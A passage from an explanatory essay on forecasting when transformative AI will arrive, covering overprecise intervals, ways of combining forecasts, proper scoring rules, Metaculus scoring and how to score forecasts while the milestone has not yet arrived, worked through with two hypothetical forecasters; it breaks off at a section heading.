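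The commenter with the five-year median accepted most of this but still thought most people should concentrate on early dates. The commenter argued that work aimed at the near future is easier to target because less will have changed by then, and that an early arrival would be more dangerous, so good work could prevent more harm.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes the probability of a scenario from its leverage, which this debate often conflates. Leverage is the good that a given strategy would be expected to do if the scenario occurred. The value of working on a scenario is its probability multiplied by its leverage. On Ord's figures, work that is useful only if AI arrives within five years has a 20% chance of mattering, and work that is useful only if it arrives later has an 80% chance. The early work therefore needs four times the leverage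 to be equally worthwhile. On the commenter's figures, which are for a somewhat different milestone, the chances are 50% each, so any advantage in leverage makes the early work more worthwhile. People who agree about leverage can therefore disagree about what to do because they assign different probabilities to the scenarios.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, agrees with Ord about broad timelines but finds the reasons to focus on early dates somewhat stronger. He suggests acting on roughly the 30% quantile, which is the end of 2030 for Ana and during 2035 for Ben, five years before Ben's median. Delaney admits that this rule is very simplistic and that in theory one should weigh every date by its probability. But the rule usefully keeps the forecast separate from the plan, so Ben can prepare for 2035 without telling anyone that he expects the milestone then.

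### Intervals that come out too narrow

The ranges people write down are usually too narrow. In 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) wrote that many people he spoke to were very confident about AI's future and would have been just as confident, and wrong, five years earlier.

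Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, describes asking respondents for 90% intervals. One question was what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. He pointed out that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever happened, because no possible result was in more than half of the intervals. Yet anyone could have answered "between 0% and 100%" and been certain to be right.

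This check doesn't require knowing the outcome, which makes it useful for a subject where outcomes may be decades away. Poor results on a single question prove little, because well-calibrated people can all be wrong about the same question. But Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, both among people who expected very little of AI and among those who expected a great deal. His respondents were volunteers from his own readership, who probably knew more about AI than most people.

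Psychologists call this overprecision, and they have found it in many settings. *Overestimating the Self, Outranking the Group* describes classic studies in which people gave 25% and 75% quantiles for unknown quantities. The truth should have fallen outside that range half the time, but it fell outside much more often. In the experiment reported in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants set ranges meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it between 30% and 35% of the time, whichever estimation method participants used.

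Part of the trouble may be that people pay little attention to the stated probability. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people express uncertainty, describes a study of software developers who estimated how long tasks would take. Developers asked for 90% intervals gave ranges no wider than those given by developers asked for 75% or even 50% intervals. If AI forecasters do the same, an "80% interval" shows which years a person has in mind but very little about how sure they are.

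People do much better when someone else supplies the range. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* summarises experiments in which people's own intervals were far too narrow, but their estimates of how likely a supplied interval was to contain the truth were well calibrated. The suggested explanation is that people judge by calling a few possibilities to mind. If someone thinks of three arrival dates, each drawn at random from their full distribution, and reports the earliest and latest as their range, that range will cover only half of the distribution on average. If they are instead given a range and use the share of the three dates that fall inside it as their probability, their estimate will be rough but right on average.

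You can check an interval the same way as a median, by coming back a day later and asking how likely the milestone is to arrive between your two dates. An interval you stated as 80% fails this check if your answer is now 55%.

*Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* notes that overprecision persists even where people are often shown to be wrong, although such feedback should reduce it. Forecasters of AGI get hardly any feedback on the date itself, and the nearest substitute is a record of smaller AI questions. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Dillon looked at 16 questions that asked for a number, such as how many machines would pass a speed benchmark. Only 2 of the 16 results fell between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the community's forecast, where about 8 should have. If the ranges had been well calibrated and the questions independent, the probability of so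 few hits would have been about 1 in 500. Half of the results showed faster progress than the community had predicted and half slower, so the ranges were mainly too narrow rather than too early or too late.

A 2016 survey of AI researchers is one exception. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only one of the survey's 90% intervals for particular achievements had proved wrong by the time the article appeared. AI had still not beaten people at the video game *Angry Birds*. But these intervals came from the combined forecasts of 352 people. Grace and colleagues averaged their whole curves, which makes a group's interval wider than most of its members' own.

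Some forecasters now correct for overprecision by hand. Brendan Halstead, for example, published probabilities of 60% and 80% for AI able to replace a company's coders, although his settings for the AI Futures model had given 70% and nearly 90% for the same two dates. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that he thought the model's figures were too confident. Kokotajlo instead became slightly more confident, because three methods of extrapolation had given him nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because he chose the inputs for all three methods himself, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

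### Combining Ana and Ben

A reader who trusts Ana and Ben equally can combine their forecasts in two ways. One is to average the curves, taking the mean of the two probabilities at each date:

F(t) = ½F_Ana(t) + ½F_Ben(t).

The other is to average the quantiles, taking the mean of the two dates at each probability:

Q(p) = ½Q_Ana(p) + ½Q_Ben(p).

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) describes averaging curves as vertical and averaging quantiles as horizontal, as they appear on a graph with years along the bottom. The table shows the results of both methods, assuming straight lines between each forecaster's stated figures. Dates count from the end of the year, so 2028.5 means the middle of 2029.

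| | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2032 | 2050 | 30% |
| Ben | 2030 | 2040 | 2060 | 10% |
| Averaged curves | 2028.5 | 2036 | 2058.3 | 20% |
| Averaged quantiles | 2029 | 2036 | 2055 | 17% |

The two methods happen to give the same median, but averaging the curves gives an 80% interval about 30 years wide, while averaging the quantiles gives one of 26 years, the average of Ana's 22 and Ben's 30. Averaged curves have wider tails because most of the early probability comes from the forecaster with the earlier dates and most of the late probability from the one with the later dates. By mid-2029, when the averaged curve reaches 10%, Ana's curve has reached nearly 15% and Ben's only about 5%.

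For distributions that have a mean and a variance, this can be written exactly. The variance of the averaged curve is

average of the forecasters' variances + variance of their means.

The second term is pure disagreement. *Forecast combinations* reviews five decades of work on the subject, and *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that both methods give the same mean but that averaging quantiles leaves this extra spread out. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends the comparison to other measures of spread and finds that averaged curves are at least as spread out in all but unusual cases. ("Linear pool" is the statisticians' name for averaging curves.)

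*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares the methods on two bell curves, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25 and the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. With equal weights, averaging the quantiles gives a single bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.375. Averaging the curves keeps both peaks and gives a standard deviation of about 1.08, nearly three times as large.

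Averaging curves means assuming that one of the forecasts is right without knowing which, while averaging quantiles means assuming that they are slightly different estimates of the same thing and that the truth probably lies in between. Suppose one forecaster has an 80% interval of 2029–2031 and another has 2049–2051. Averaging their quantiles gives 2039–2041, a period that both consider very unlikely. That compromise is absurd if they disagree because one thinks current methods will lead to AGI and the other thinks a new discovery is needed. It may be quite sensible if they use the same forecasting method and differ only in their estimate of how fast computing power grows.

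The right choice also depends on whether the original intervals are wide enough. If Ana and Ben were both well calibrated, each would already have allowed for facts that the other knows. Averaging their curves would add their disagreement to that uncertainty and make the combined range too wide. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proposes corrections for this. If their intervals are too narrow, averaging the quantiles leaves the combined interval too narrow as well. Statisticians give conflicting advice, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* suggests finding out which method works better for the application, or averaging at an angle between the two. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that most applications still average curves.

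Nobody can run that test yet on forecasts of when AGI will arrive. But the evidence on overprecision favours averaging the curves. So does the kind of disagreement, since people with early and late dates often have different accounts of how AI will develop. Ord says one could do a lot worse than a mixture of the three forecasts from 2023, which amounts to averaging their curves. AI Futures Project also uses a weighted mixture to combine its three methods.

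Averaging curves also works better when a forecaster thinks the milestone may never come. If Ben gave 15% to never, he would have no 90% quantile to average with Ana's, but he would still have a probability for every date. With an odd number of forecasters, taking the median instead of the mean avoids the problem and gives the same combined curve whether you work vertically or horizontally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues combined their respondents' curves by a median method. They could have kept the 15 people who answered "never" by entering each as a flat line at zero.

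## Scoring a forecast once the date is known

Suppose the milestone arrives, the panel announces the date, and Ana and Ben want to know whose published forecast was better. The answer depends on the date and on the scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number for accuracy. Several scoring rules are in common use. The examples below use two arrival dates: the end of 2029, three years before Ana's median, and the end of 2045, five years after Ben's.

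### Why honesty should earn the best score

The simplest case is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone arrives by the end of 2030. Ana says 30% and Ben says 10%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2029, Ana scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and Ben scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If it arrives in 2045, they score 0.09 and 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

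Forecasters who know the rule may adjust their answers to suit it, so a good rule should give them nothing to gain by doing so. Suppose Ana believes the probability is p but is thinking of reporting r. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (r − p)² is smallest when r = p, so she expects the best score if she reports exactly what she believes. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The Brier score is strictly proper, because every other report has a worse expected score.

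Absolute error looks just as reasonable, but it isn't proper. Under that rule Ana's penalty is the plain difference between her report and the outcome, and she expects it to be

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r.

This expected penalty is linear in r, so it is lowest at either 0% or 100%. Ana does best to report 0% if her credence is below 50% and 100% if it is above 50%. With her actual credence of 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports it honestly and 0.30 if she reports 0%. Under the Brier score, the honest report has the lower expected penalty, 0.21 compared with 0.30 for reporting 0%.

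Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a die. Suppose you forecast whether it will land on six, and your score is the probability you gave to the actual outcome. If you give a six its true chance of about 17%, you average 0.72, but if you say 5%, you average 0.80.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a scoring rule that forecasters couldn't game by misreporting their beliefs. John McCarthy first stated the general idea of propriety clearly in 1956.

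### The log score

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. The log score is also strictly proper.

To apply the logarithmic score to a date, we can use the periods between the entries in Ana's and Ben's table. If the date is the end of 2029, it falls in 2029–2030, to which Ana gave 20% (30 − 10) and Ben 6% (10 − 4). Their scores are ln 0.20 = −1.61 and ln 0.06 = −2.81. If the date is the end of 2045, it falls in 2041–2050, to which Ana gave 10% and Ben 25%, so their scores are −2.30 and −1.39.

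The gap between two log scores depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) point out in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this gap is the logarithm of the Bayes factor, the number by which the outcome should multiply your relative trust in the two forecasts. If you trusted Ana and Ben equally beforehand, arrival at the end of 2029 should raise your trust in Ana's forecast to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.06), or 77%. Arrival at the end of 2045 should raise your trust in Ben's to 71%. A single arrival date can't raise your trust much further than this unless one forecaster had nearly ruled that date out.

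The log score differs most from the Brier score on near-certain forecasts. One example is the forum writer who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 at less than 0.02%. If AGI does arrive by then, a forecast of 0.02% gets a Brier score of 0.9996 and a more cautious forecast of 1% gets 0.9801, which is hardly different. Their log scores are −8.5 and −4.6. If AGI doesn't arrive, the log score of the 0.02% forecast is better by only about 0.01. A forecast of exactly 0%, the bottom of the writer's range, would get a log score of minus infinity if AGI arrived.

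I don't think this severity is a defect when the event matters as much as AGI, since 1% and 0.02% could justify very different precautions. But one bad miss can outweigh years of good forecasts, so organisers often limit how extreme a probability can be. Metaculus accepts only probabilities from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes-or-no questions, so the forum writer could not have entered 0.02% there.

Taking the logarithm keeps the score from encouraging forecasters to pile probability onto their mode. The raw probability already shows who was closer, but using it as the score failed with the die, and the equivalent rule for whole distributions fails too.

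An example from Gneiting and Raftery shows how strongly the raw-probability rule can reward forecasts that are too narrow. It uses 16,015 records of forecast and measured air pressure, with each forecast based on five runs of a weather model. The typical error was 1.55 times as large as the spread among the runs implied, so the forecasts needed widening. Gneiting and Raftery drew a bell curve around the average of the five runs and looked for the width that gave the best average score. Under the log score, the best width was 2.41 times the original spread. Under the raw-probability rule, it was 0.05 times, so a forecaster seeking the best score would have made forecasts that were already too narrow even narrower.

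### Squared error over all dates

The log score doesn't depend on how far the rest of a forecaster's probability was from the actual date. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2029, a third forecaster who gave 20% to 2029–2030 and 80% to dates after 2060 ties with Ana at −1.61, although most of Ana's remaining probability was on the next ten years.

Statisticians disagree about whether a score should depend on how far a forecast was from the true value. Gneiting and Raftery cite one who argued that only the probability close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions, and they note that atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that are sensitive to distance. I think the atmospheric scientists have the better case for AI timelines, because if the date turns out to be 2029, someone who planned for 2032 is in much less trouble than someone who planned for 2070.

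The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does take distance into account. It treats every date on the cumulative curve as a separate yes-or-no question, works out a Brier score for each and adds them all up. If x is the arrival date,

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{x ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{x ≤ t} is 0 for dates before arrival and 1 from arrival onwards. Lower is better. Honesty gives the best expected Brier score at each date, so it gives the best expected total as well.

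We can get a rough version by adding up the squared errors at just the six dates in the table. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2029, the right answer is 0 for 2028 and 1 for the other five dates. Ana's total is

0.10² + 0.70² + 0.50² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.07² = 0.80,

and Ben's is 1.77. The third forecaster, who tied with Ana on the log score, gets 3.20. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2045, the right answer is 0 up to 2040 and 1 after that, and the totals are 1.00 for Ana and 0.37 for Ben.

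Half of those six dates come before 2033, so the rough version gives the early years extra weight. To weight all years equally, we can join the entries with straight lines, start both curves from zero at the end of 2026, and integrate to the end of 2060. Ana then scores 2.7 and Ben 7.5 if arrival comes at the end of 2029, while Ana scores 7.4 and Ben 3.5 if it comes at the end of 2045.

These figures are in years. The CRPS of a single date given with no uncertainty is the number of years by which it was wrong. A pundit who said "the end of 2032" would score 3 for arrival in 2029 and 13 for arrival in 2045. Ana's median is the same, but she does slightly better in the first case and much better in the second because she spread her probability out. If the milestone arrived at the end of 2032, the pundit would do better, with a score of 0 against her 1.8.

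A CRPS is hard to interpret without a baseline. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* uses a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible outcomes, which would have scored 0.172 on the questions it examined. The equivalent baseline for the Brier score is 0.25, which anyone can get by forecasting 50% every time.

If part of Ana's last 7% is for "never", her curve never reaches 100%, and the total squared error after arrival keeps growing without limit. The integral therefore needs an end date, such as 2060. You can also weight the dates unequally, and the rule remains proper, as Gneiting and Raftery explain. A government planning for the next decade might count only the dates up to 2036. The score would then not depend on how forecasters distributed their probability after 2036, so they would have no reason to think hard about it.

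### Scoring a year given for a stated probability

Surveys often ask for the year by which the milestone is 10% or 50% likely. These answers need their own scoring rule, because applying the Brier score to "10% by my date" as a yes-or-no forecast would encourage dishonest answers. *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* (Kiefer, 2016) shows that the forecaster's best answer would then be at one extreme of the possible range. If Ana honestly names the end of 2028, she expects a Brier score of 0.09. If she names tomorrow instead, the milestone almost certainly won't have arrived, so she expects a better score of about 0.01.

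The quantile score, also called the pinball score, fixes this by penalising the distance in years at two different rates. If α is the probability in the question, r is the year the forecaster names and x is the arrival date, the penalty is

α × (x − r) if the milestone arrives after r, and
(1 − α) × (r − x) if it arrives before r.

Ana's 10% date is 2028. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2029, it comes a year after her date, so her penalty is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. It comes a year before Ben's 10% date of 2030, so his penalty is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both dates are a year off, but Ben's error is more serious because he gave arrival that early less than a 10% chance.

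To see why this rule is proper, suppose Ana considers naming a slightly later date. Each extra day adds (1 − α) of a day to her penalty if the milestone arrives before her date, which she thinks has probability F(r). It saves her α of a day if the milestone arrives later, which has probability 1 − F(r). The expected gain and loss balance when

(1 − α) × F(r) = α × (1 − F(r)),

which simplifies to F(r) = α. So her best answer is the date at which her curve actually reaches α.

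For the median, both rates are one half, and the penalty is half the absolute error in years. Absolute error is therefore a good rule for scoring a median date, although it is a bad one for scoring a probability. If you offered a prize only for naming the exact year of arrival, the best answer would be the mode. Ben should say 2040 if he is scored by absolute error, and 2031 or 2032 if only the exact year wins. A journalist who asks experts when AGI will arrive doesn't state a scoring rule, so each expert chooses one without saying so.

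These proofs assume that forecasters want the best expected score. Kiefer warns that if you pay forecasters according to their scores, those who dislike risk may distort their answers even under a proper rule, and he proposes a lottery to prevent this. To apply it to Ana's 10% date, you would draw a date at random. If the drawn date is later than the one she named, she wins a prize only if the milestone arrives by the drawn date. Otherwise, she has a fixed 10% chance of winning the same prize. If she names her true 10% date, she always gets whichever bet she thinks is better. Because there is only one prize, her attitude to risk doesn't affect which date she should name.

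### Scoring an interval

People check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often such claims come true, by counting how often a person's intervals contain the truth. But the count is a bad scoring rule, because a forecaster can get the most hits by making every interval extremely wide. "Between 2027 and 3000" will almost certainly beat Ana's 2028–2050.

Requiring exactly 80% hits doesn't help much. A person with no knowledge of the subject can get four hits out of five by giving extremely wide intervals for four questions and a one-second interval for the fifth. Gneiting and Raftery say that forecasters should make their distributions as sharp as they can, meaning concentrated in a small range, while staying calibrated.

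The interval score rewards both qualities. For an 80% interval from l to u, it is

(u − l) + 10 × (the distance by which the outcome misses the interval),

and lower is better. The penalty for a miss depends on the stated probability. In general, the multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval, so it is 10 for an 80% interval and 20 for a 90% interval.

Ana's interval, 2028–2050, is 22 years wide, and Ben's, 2030–2060, is 30. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2029, Ana scores 22. Ben scores 30 + 10 × 1 = 40 because the outcome misses his interval by a year. If it arrives at the end of 2045, both intervals contain it, so Ana scores 22 and Ben scores 30. The person who said 2027–3000 would score 973 in both cases.

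The multiplier of 10 comes from the quantile score. As *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) sets out, the interval score is the sum of the quantile scores for the 10% and 90% dates, divided by 0.1. For arrival at the end of 2029, Ben's quantile scores are 0.9 for his early date and 0.1 × 31 = 3.1 for his late one, so his interval score is 4 / 0.1 = 40. Forecasters get the best expected quantile score on each date by stating the date they believe, so stating both honestly also gives them the best expected interval score.

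This works only if everyone agrees how much probability lies on each side of the interval. Someone who says "80% between these dates" might put 1% before the interval and 19% after it. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) says that comparing intervals that specify only their total coverage is difficult and perhaps impossible. It also notes that no scoring rule can get people to report the shortest interval with a given coverage. Anyone collecting AI timelines should therefore ask for the 10% and 90% dates rather than "an 80% range".

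Gneiting and Raftery also tested three methods for making 95% intervals on simulated data, with 100,000 forecasts each. Each method's intervals contained the outcome 95% of the time, to within a tenth of a percentage point, so hit rates did not distinguish them. The average widths were 3.79, 4.00 and 5.45, which would favor the first method, but its intervals shrank to a single point just when the outcome was most uncertain. The interval score ranked the standard method first at 9.55, the narrowest second at 10.64 and the widest third at 16.09.

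### Why the rules disagree about 2045

Here are Ana's and Ben's scores under three of these rules. Higher is better for the log score, and lower is better for the other two.

| | Ana, end of 2029 | Ben, end of 2029 | Ana, end of 2045 | Ben, end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score by period | −1.61 | −2.81 | −2.30 | −1.39 |
| Squared error over six dates | 0.80 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 80% interval score | 22 | 40 | 22 | 30 |

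Ana wins on all three rules if the milestone arrives at the end of 2029. If it arrives at the end of 2045, Ben wins on the log score and the squared error, but Ana wins on the interval score. All three rules are proper, so neither forecaster could have expected to score better by reporting anything other than their real views.

*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper about financial portfolios, explains that the interval score samples just two quantiles, while the CRPS combines performance at every quantile. This difference causes the disagreement. The quantile scores for arrival at the end of 2045 show how much the interval score leaves out.

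| Quantile | Ana's date | Ana's penalty | Ben's date | Ben's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 1.7 | 2030 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2032 | 6.5 | 2040 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2050 | 0.5 | 2060 | 1.5 |

Ana beats Ben only on the 90% date, where hers was 5 years too late and his was 15, but that is enough to give her the better interval score. That score leaves out her large error at the median, even though she had given an 80% chance to arrival by 2040. With the median included, Ben's three penalties add up to 5.5 and Ana's to 8.7, so Ben wins.

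Even the ranking by interval score depends on how you measure width. Gneiting and Raftery prove that the rule stays proper if you replace years with any increasing scale chosen in advance. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes this family of rules, in which the penalty for an interval that contains the truth grows with its width on the chosen scale. One sensible scale is the logarithm of the waiting time, which treats the step from 2 years to 4 as equal to the step from 20 to 40. Counting from the end of 2026, Ana's interval runs from 2 to 24 years, a factor of 12, and Ben's runs from 4 to 34, a factor of 8.5. Ben's interval is therefore narrower on this scale, with a width of 2.14 against Ana's 2.48, so he scores better than Ana if the date is 2045, reversing the result in years.

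More data wouldn't necessarily settle such disputes. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would beat everyone in the long run under any strictly proper rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2014) shows that the rankings agree if the forecasters use correct models with no estimation error and the better-informed one knows everything the other knows. AGI forecasters meet none of these conditions. They use different models, all of them doubtful, and each knows things the others don't.

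Ana and Ben should agree before the milestone arrives on a scoring rule that suits what they want the forecasts for. If they have published whole curves, I see little reason to use the interval score, which ignores most of each curve. The CRPS is a better default for anyone making plans, because it rewards forecasts for being close to the actual date. The log score is better for deciding whose view of AI to trust next time.

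### How Metaculus scores a date

Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus bases its scores on the log score. A Metaculus question about a date covers a range that can be open at either end, so forecasters can put some of their probability outside it. If the question about Ana and Ben's milestone ran from the end of 2026 to the end of 2060, with the late end open, Ana would put 7% after 2060 and Ben 10%.

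Metaculus publishes two scores for each forecast. The Baseline score compares the forecast with chance. If the milestone arrives within the range, it is

Baseline score = 100 × (ln d − ln b) ÷ 2,

where d is the forecast's probability density on the arrival date and b is the density of a "chance" forecast. The scale is set so that a forecast spread evenly over the range, with nothing beyond it, has a density of 1. When one end is open, the chance forecast puts 5% beyond that end and spreads the rest evenly, so b = 0.95. Metaculus published this formula in 2024, and the best and worst possible Baseline scores it now lists for such questions, +183 and −230, are the same as then.

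The range in this example is 34 years long. Ana gave 10% a year to 2029 and 2030, so her density there is 0.10 × 34 = 3.4. Ben gave 3% a year, so his is 1.02. If the milestone arrives at the end of 2029, Ana's Baseline score is +64 and Ben's is +4. If it arrives at the end of 2045, they score −51 and −6. Ben does slightly worse than chance in the second case because he gave 2.5% to each year of the 2040s, and the even spread gives each year 2.8%. (Metaculus also adds 0.01 to every density, which prevents scores of minus infinity and changes these figures by a point or so.)

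A Baseline score depends heavily on the range of dates the question offers. If the question had offered dates up to 2100, the even spread would have put much less probability on each year, and Ben's −6 would have become +33 with no change in his forecast. So it makes no sense to compare one person's Baseline score on a question that ends in 2060 with another's on a question that ends in 2100.

The Peer score avoids this problem. It is based on the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the length of the range cancels out and all participants' scores add up to zero. The published formula multiplies the average difference by 100. But for questions about dates and numbers, the listed extremes of +408 and −408 are half of what that formula would allow, so Metaculus apparently halves the result, as it does for the Baseline score. If so,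 Ana gets +60 and Ben −60 for arrival at the end of 2029, and Ana gets −46 and Ben +46 for arrival at the end of 2045.

If the milestone arrives after the last date in the range, Metaculus has no density to use. Instead, it scores the total probability each forecaster placed beyond the range, as it would for a yes-or-no question about whether the date will be later than the last one offered. The score is the same whether the forecaster was thinking of 2061, 2300 or never. Ben does better than Ana here because he gave this outcome 10% and she gave it 7%.

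The rules are less clear about what counts as chance in this case. If Metaculus compared Ana's 7% with the 50% it uses for ordinary yes-or-no questions, her Baseline score would be −284, which is below the lowest possible score it lists for a date question. Metaculus more likely uses the 5% that the chance forecast puts beyond an open end. Ana would then score +17 and Ben +35, so both would earn points for an outcome they thought unlikely.

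Metaculus divides tournament prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and people with negative totals get nothing. It calls this essentially proper for a tournament with enough independent questions. With only a few closely related questions about AGI, squaring could encourage gambling. An even chance of a total of 0 or 100 averages 5,000 after squaring, twice the 2,500 from a certain total of 50.

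Metaculus also averages each score over the time from the question's opening to its scheduled close. People can update their forecasts, and each forecast counts for as long as it stands. If the event happens early, everyone scores zero for the remaining time. Suppose Ana's question were due to close at the end of 2060 and she never updated her forecast. Her +64 for arrival at the end of 2029 would count for only 3 of the 34 years, so it would average about +6. Her −51 for arrival in 2045 would count for 19 years and average about −29.

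The zeros reduce the scores of people who correctly expect an early arrival, but without them forecasters could gain by exaggerating the chance of one. Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of failing a review this week and being fired immediately, and otherwise a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. An honest forecaster says 24% this week and 5% afterwards. A dishonest one could say 99% this week and then drop to 5%, knowing that only a firing can end the question early. If the average stopped when the question resolved, the honest forecaster would expect a score of +36 and the dishonest one +68. With the zeros included, the honest forecaster would expect +56 and the dishonest one +48. Without the zeros, forecasters could exploit an AGI question in the same way by announcing each year that AGI was nearly certain to arrive within months.

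## Scoring while the milestone has not arrived

The scoring rules for dates all need an arrival date, and Ana and Ben may have to wait decades for one. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, they know only that its date is later than that. Statisticians call such a date censored. The same problem arises in medical studies, which often end while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that those patients lived at least until the study ended.

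### Counting only the arrivals

Scoring only the milestones that have arrived so far favours forecasters who give early dates, even if those dates are too early.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast 100 milestones, each applying their own curve to all of them, and Ben's curve is exactly right. Four milestones arrive by the end of 2028 and six more by the end of 2030. Ana gave those two periods probabilities of 10% and 20%, while Ben gave them 4% and 6%. Ana gets a better log score than Ben on each of the ten milestones that arrived, averaging −1.89 to his −2.98, even though Ben correctly predicted how many would arrive.

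Scoring the other 90 milestones as well corrects this. Ana gave 70% to arrival after 2030 or never, which scores ln 0.70 = −0.36, and Ben gave it 90%, which scores −0.11. Over all 100 milestones, Ana averages −0.51 and Ben −0.39, so Ben wins. If Ana's curve had been right, 30 milestones would have arrived and she would have won, averaging −0.80 to Ben's −0.96. Counting only the arrivals puts Ana ahead in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which of them was right.

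*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same thing in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and an "extremist" adds 2.5 to each of the first one's predictions. The first forecaster's average error is 0.64, and the extremist's is 2.51. But on the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist has the smaller error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. The public often judges forecasters on extreme outcomes alone. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, without asking how many other crises they had predicted.

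*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted instead of by what happened. For AI, that would mean collecting all forecasts that gave a milestone about a 30% chance of arriving by some date now past, and counting how many of those milestones had arrived by then. The same method guards against the opposite mistake of collecting only the early dates that passed without the milestone arriving.

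### Giving credit for "not yet"

The remedy is to score the probability that each forecaster gave to the milestone not having arrived yet. If c is the date on which we do the scoring, the log score becomes

ln f(x) if the milestone arrived at x, on or before c, and
ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not arrived by c,

where f is the forecaster's probability density. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this rule is proper, and *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) proves that it is strictly proper for what an observer can actually see. The reason is fairly simple. On the scoring date, "later or never" is just one more possible answer alongside all the earlier dates, and the log score already rewards honesty on questions with several possible answers.

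Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) extend this to other scoring rules in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. They censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome, by combining all the probability after the scoring date, and then apply any proper rule. The result tests only the part of the curve up to that date. Someone who agreed with Ana up to 2030 but gave the remaining 70% to "never" would get the same score as Ana at the end of 2030.

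The ratio of two forecasters' "not yet" probabilities shows how strongly the wait favours one over the other.

| Nothing has arrived by the end of | Ana's probability of this | Ben's probability of this | Evidence for Ben over Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 90% | 96% | 1.07 to 1 |
| 2030 | 70% | 90% | 1.29 to 1 |
| 2032 | 50% | 80% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 2040 | 20% | 50% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 2060 | 7% | 10% | 1.43 to 1 |

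Six years without an arrival is weak evidence for Ben's forecast. If you trusted Ana and Ben equally at the end of 2026, it should raise your trust in Ben's forecast from 50% to only 62%. Arrival at the end of 2029 would have favoured Ana by 3.3 to 1. The wait is weaker evidence because both thought a wait of several years was quite likely.

The evidence favoring Ben's forecast over Ana's also stops growing. Ben gave a 25% chance that the milestone would not arrive by the end of 2050, including 15 points for arrival in the next decade. Ana gave a 10% chance, including only 3 points for that decade. Another decade without an arrival would therefore surprise Ben more, and the ratio of their remaining probabilities would fall from 2.5 (25/10) to 1.43 (10/7).

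Until the milestone arrives, a forecaster who gave a lower probability of arrival by every date always has the better score. Someone who gave 100% to "never" has a perfect log score of 0 until the day of arrival, when it drops to minus infinity. A sceptic's lead in 2030 is therefore evidence for the sceptic's forecast, but only as strong as the ratio between the probabilities the two forecasters gave to the milestone not arriving by then.

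Successive deadlines for the same milestone are also not independent tests. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, the evidence favours Ben by 1.6 to 1, and that figure already reflects its absence at the end of 2028 and 2030. Multiplying the ratios for all three deadlines gives 2.2, which counts the earlier years more than once. Updating in steps requires the probability that the milestone wouldn't arrive in the latest period, given that it hadn't arrived before. For 2029–2030 that is 70 ÷ 90 for Ana and 90 ÷ 96 for Ben, a ratio of 1.21. For 2031–2032 the ratio is 1.24, and 1.07 × 1.21 × 1.24 comes to 1.6. A critic who writes every January that another AGI prediction has failed may also be counting the same years repeatedly.

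### Squared error up to today

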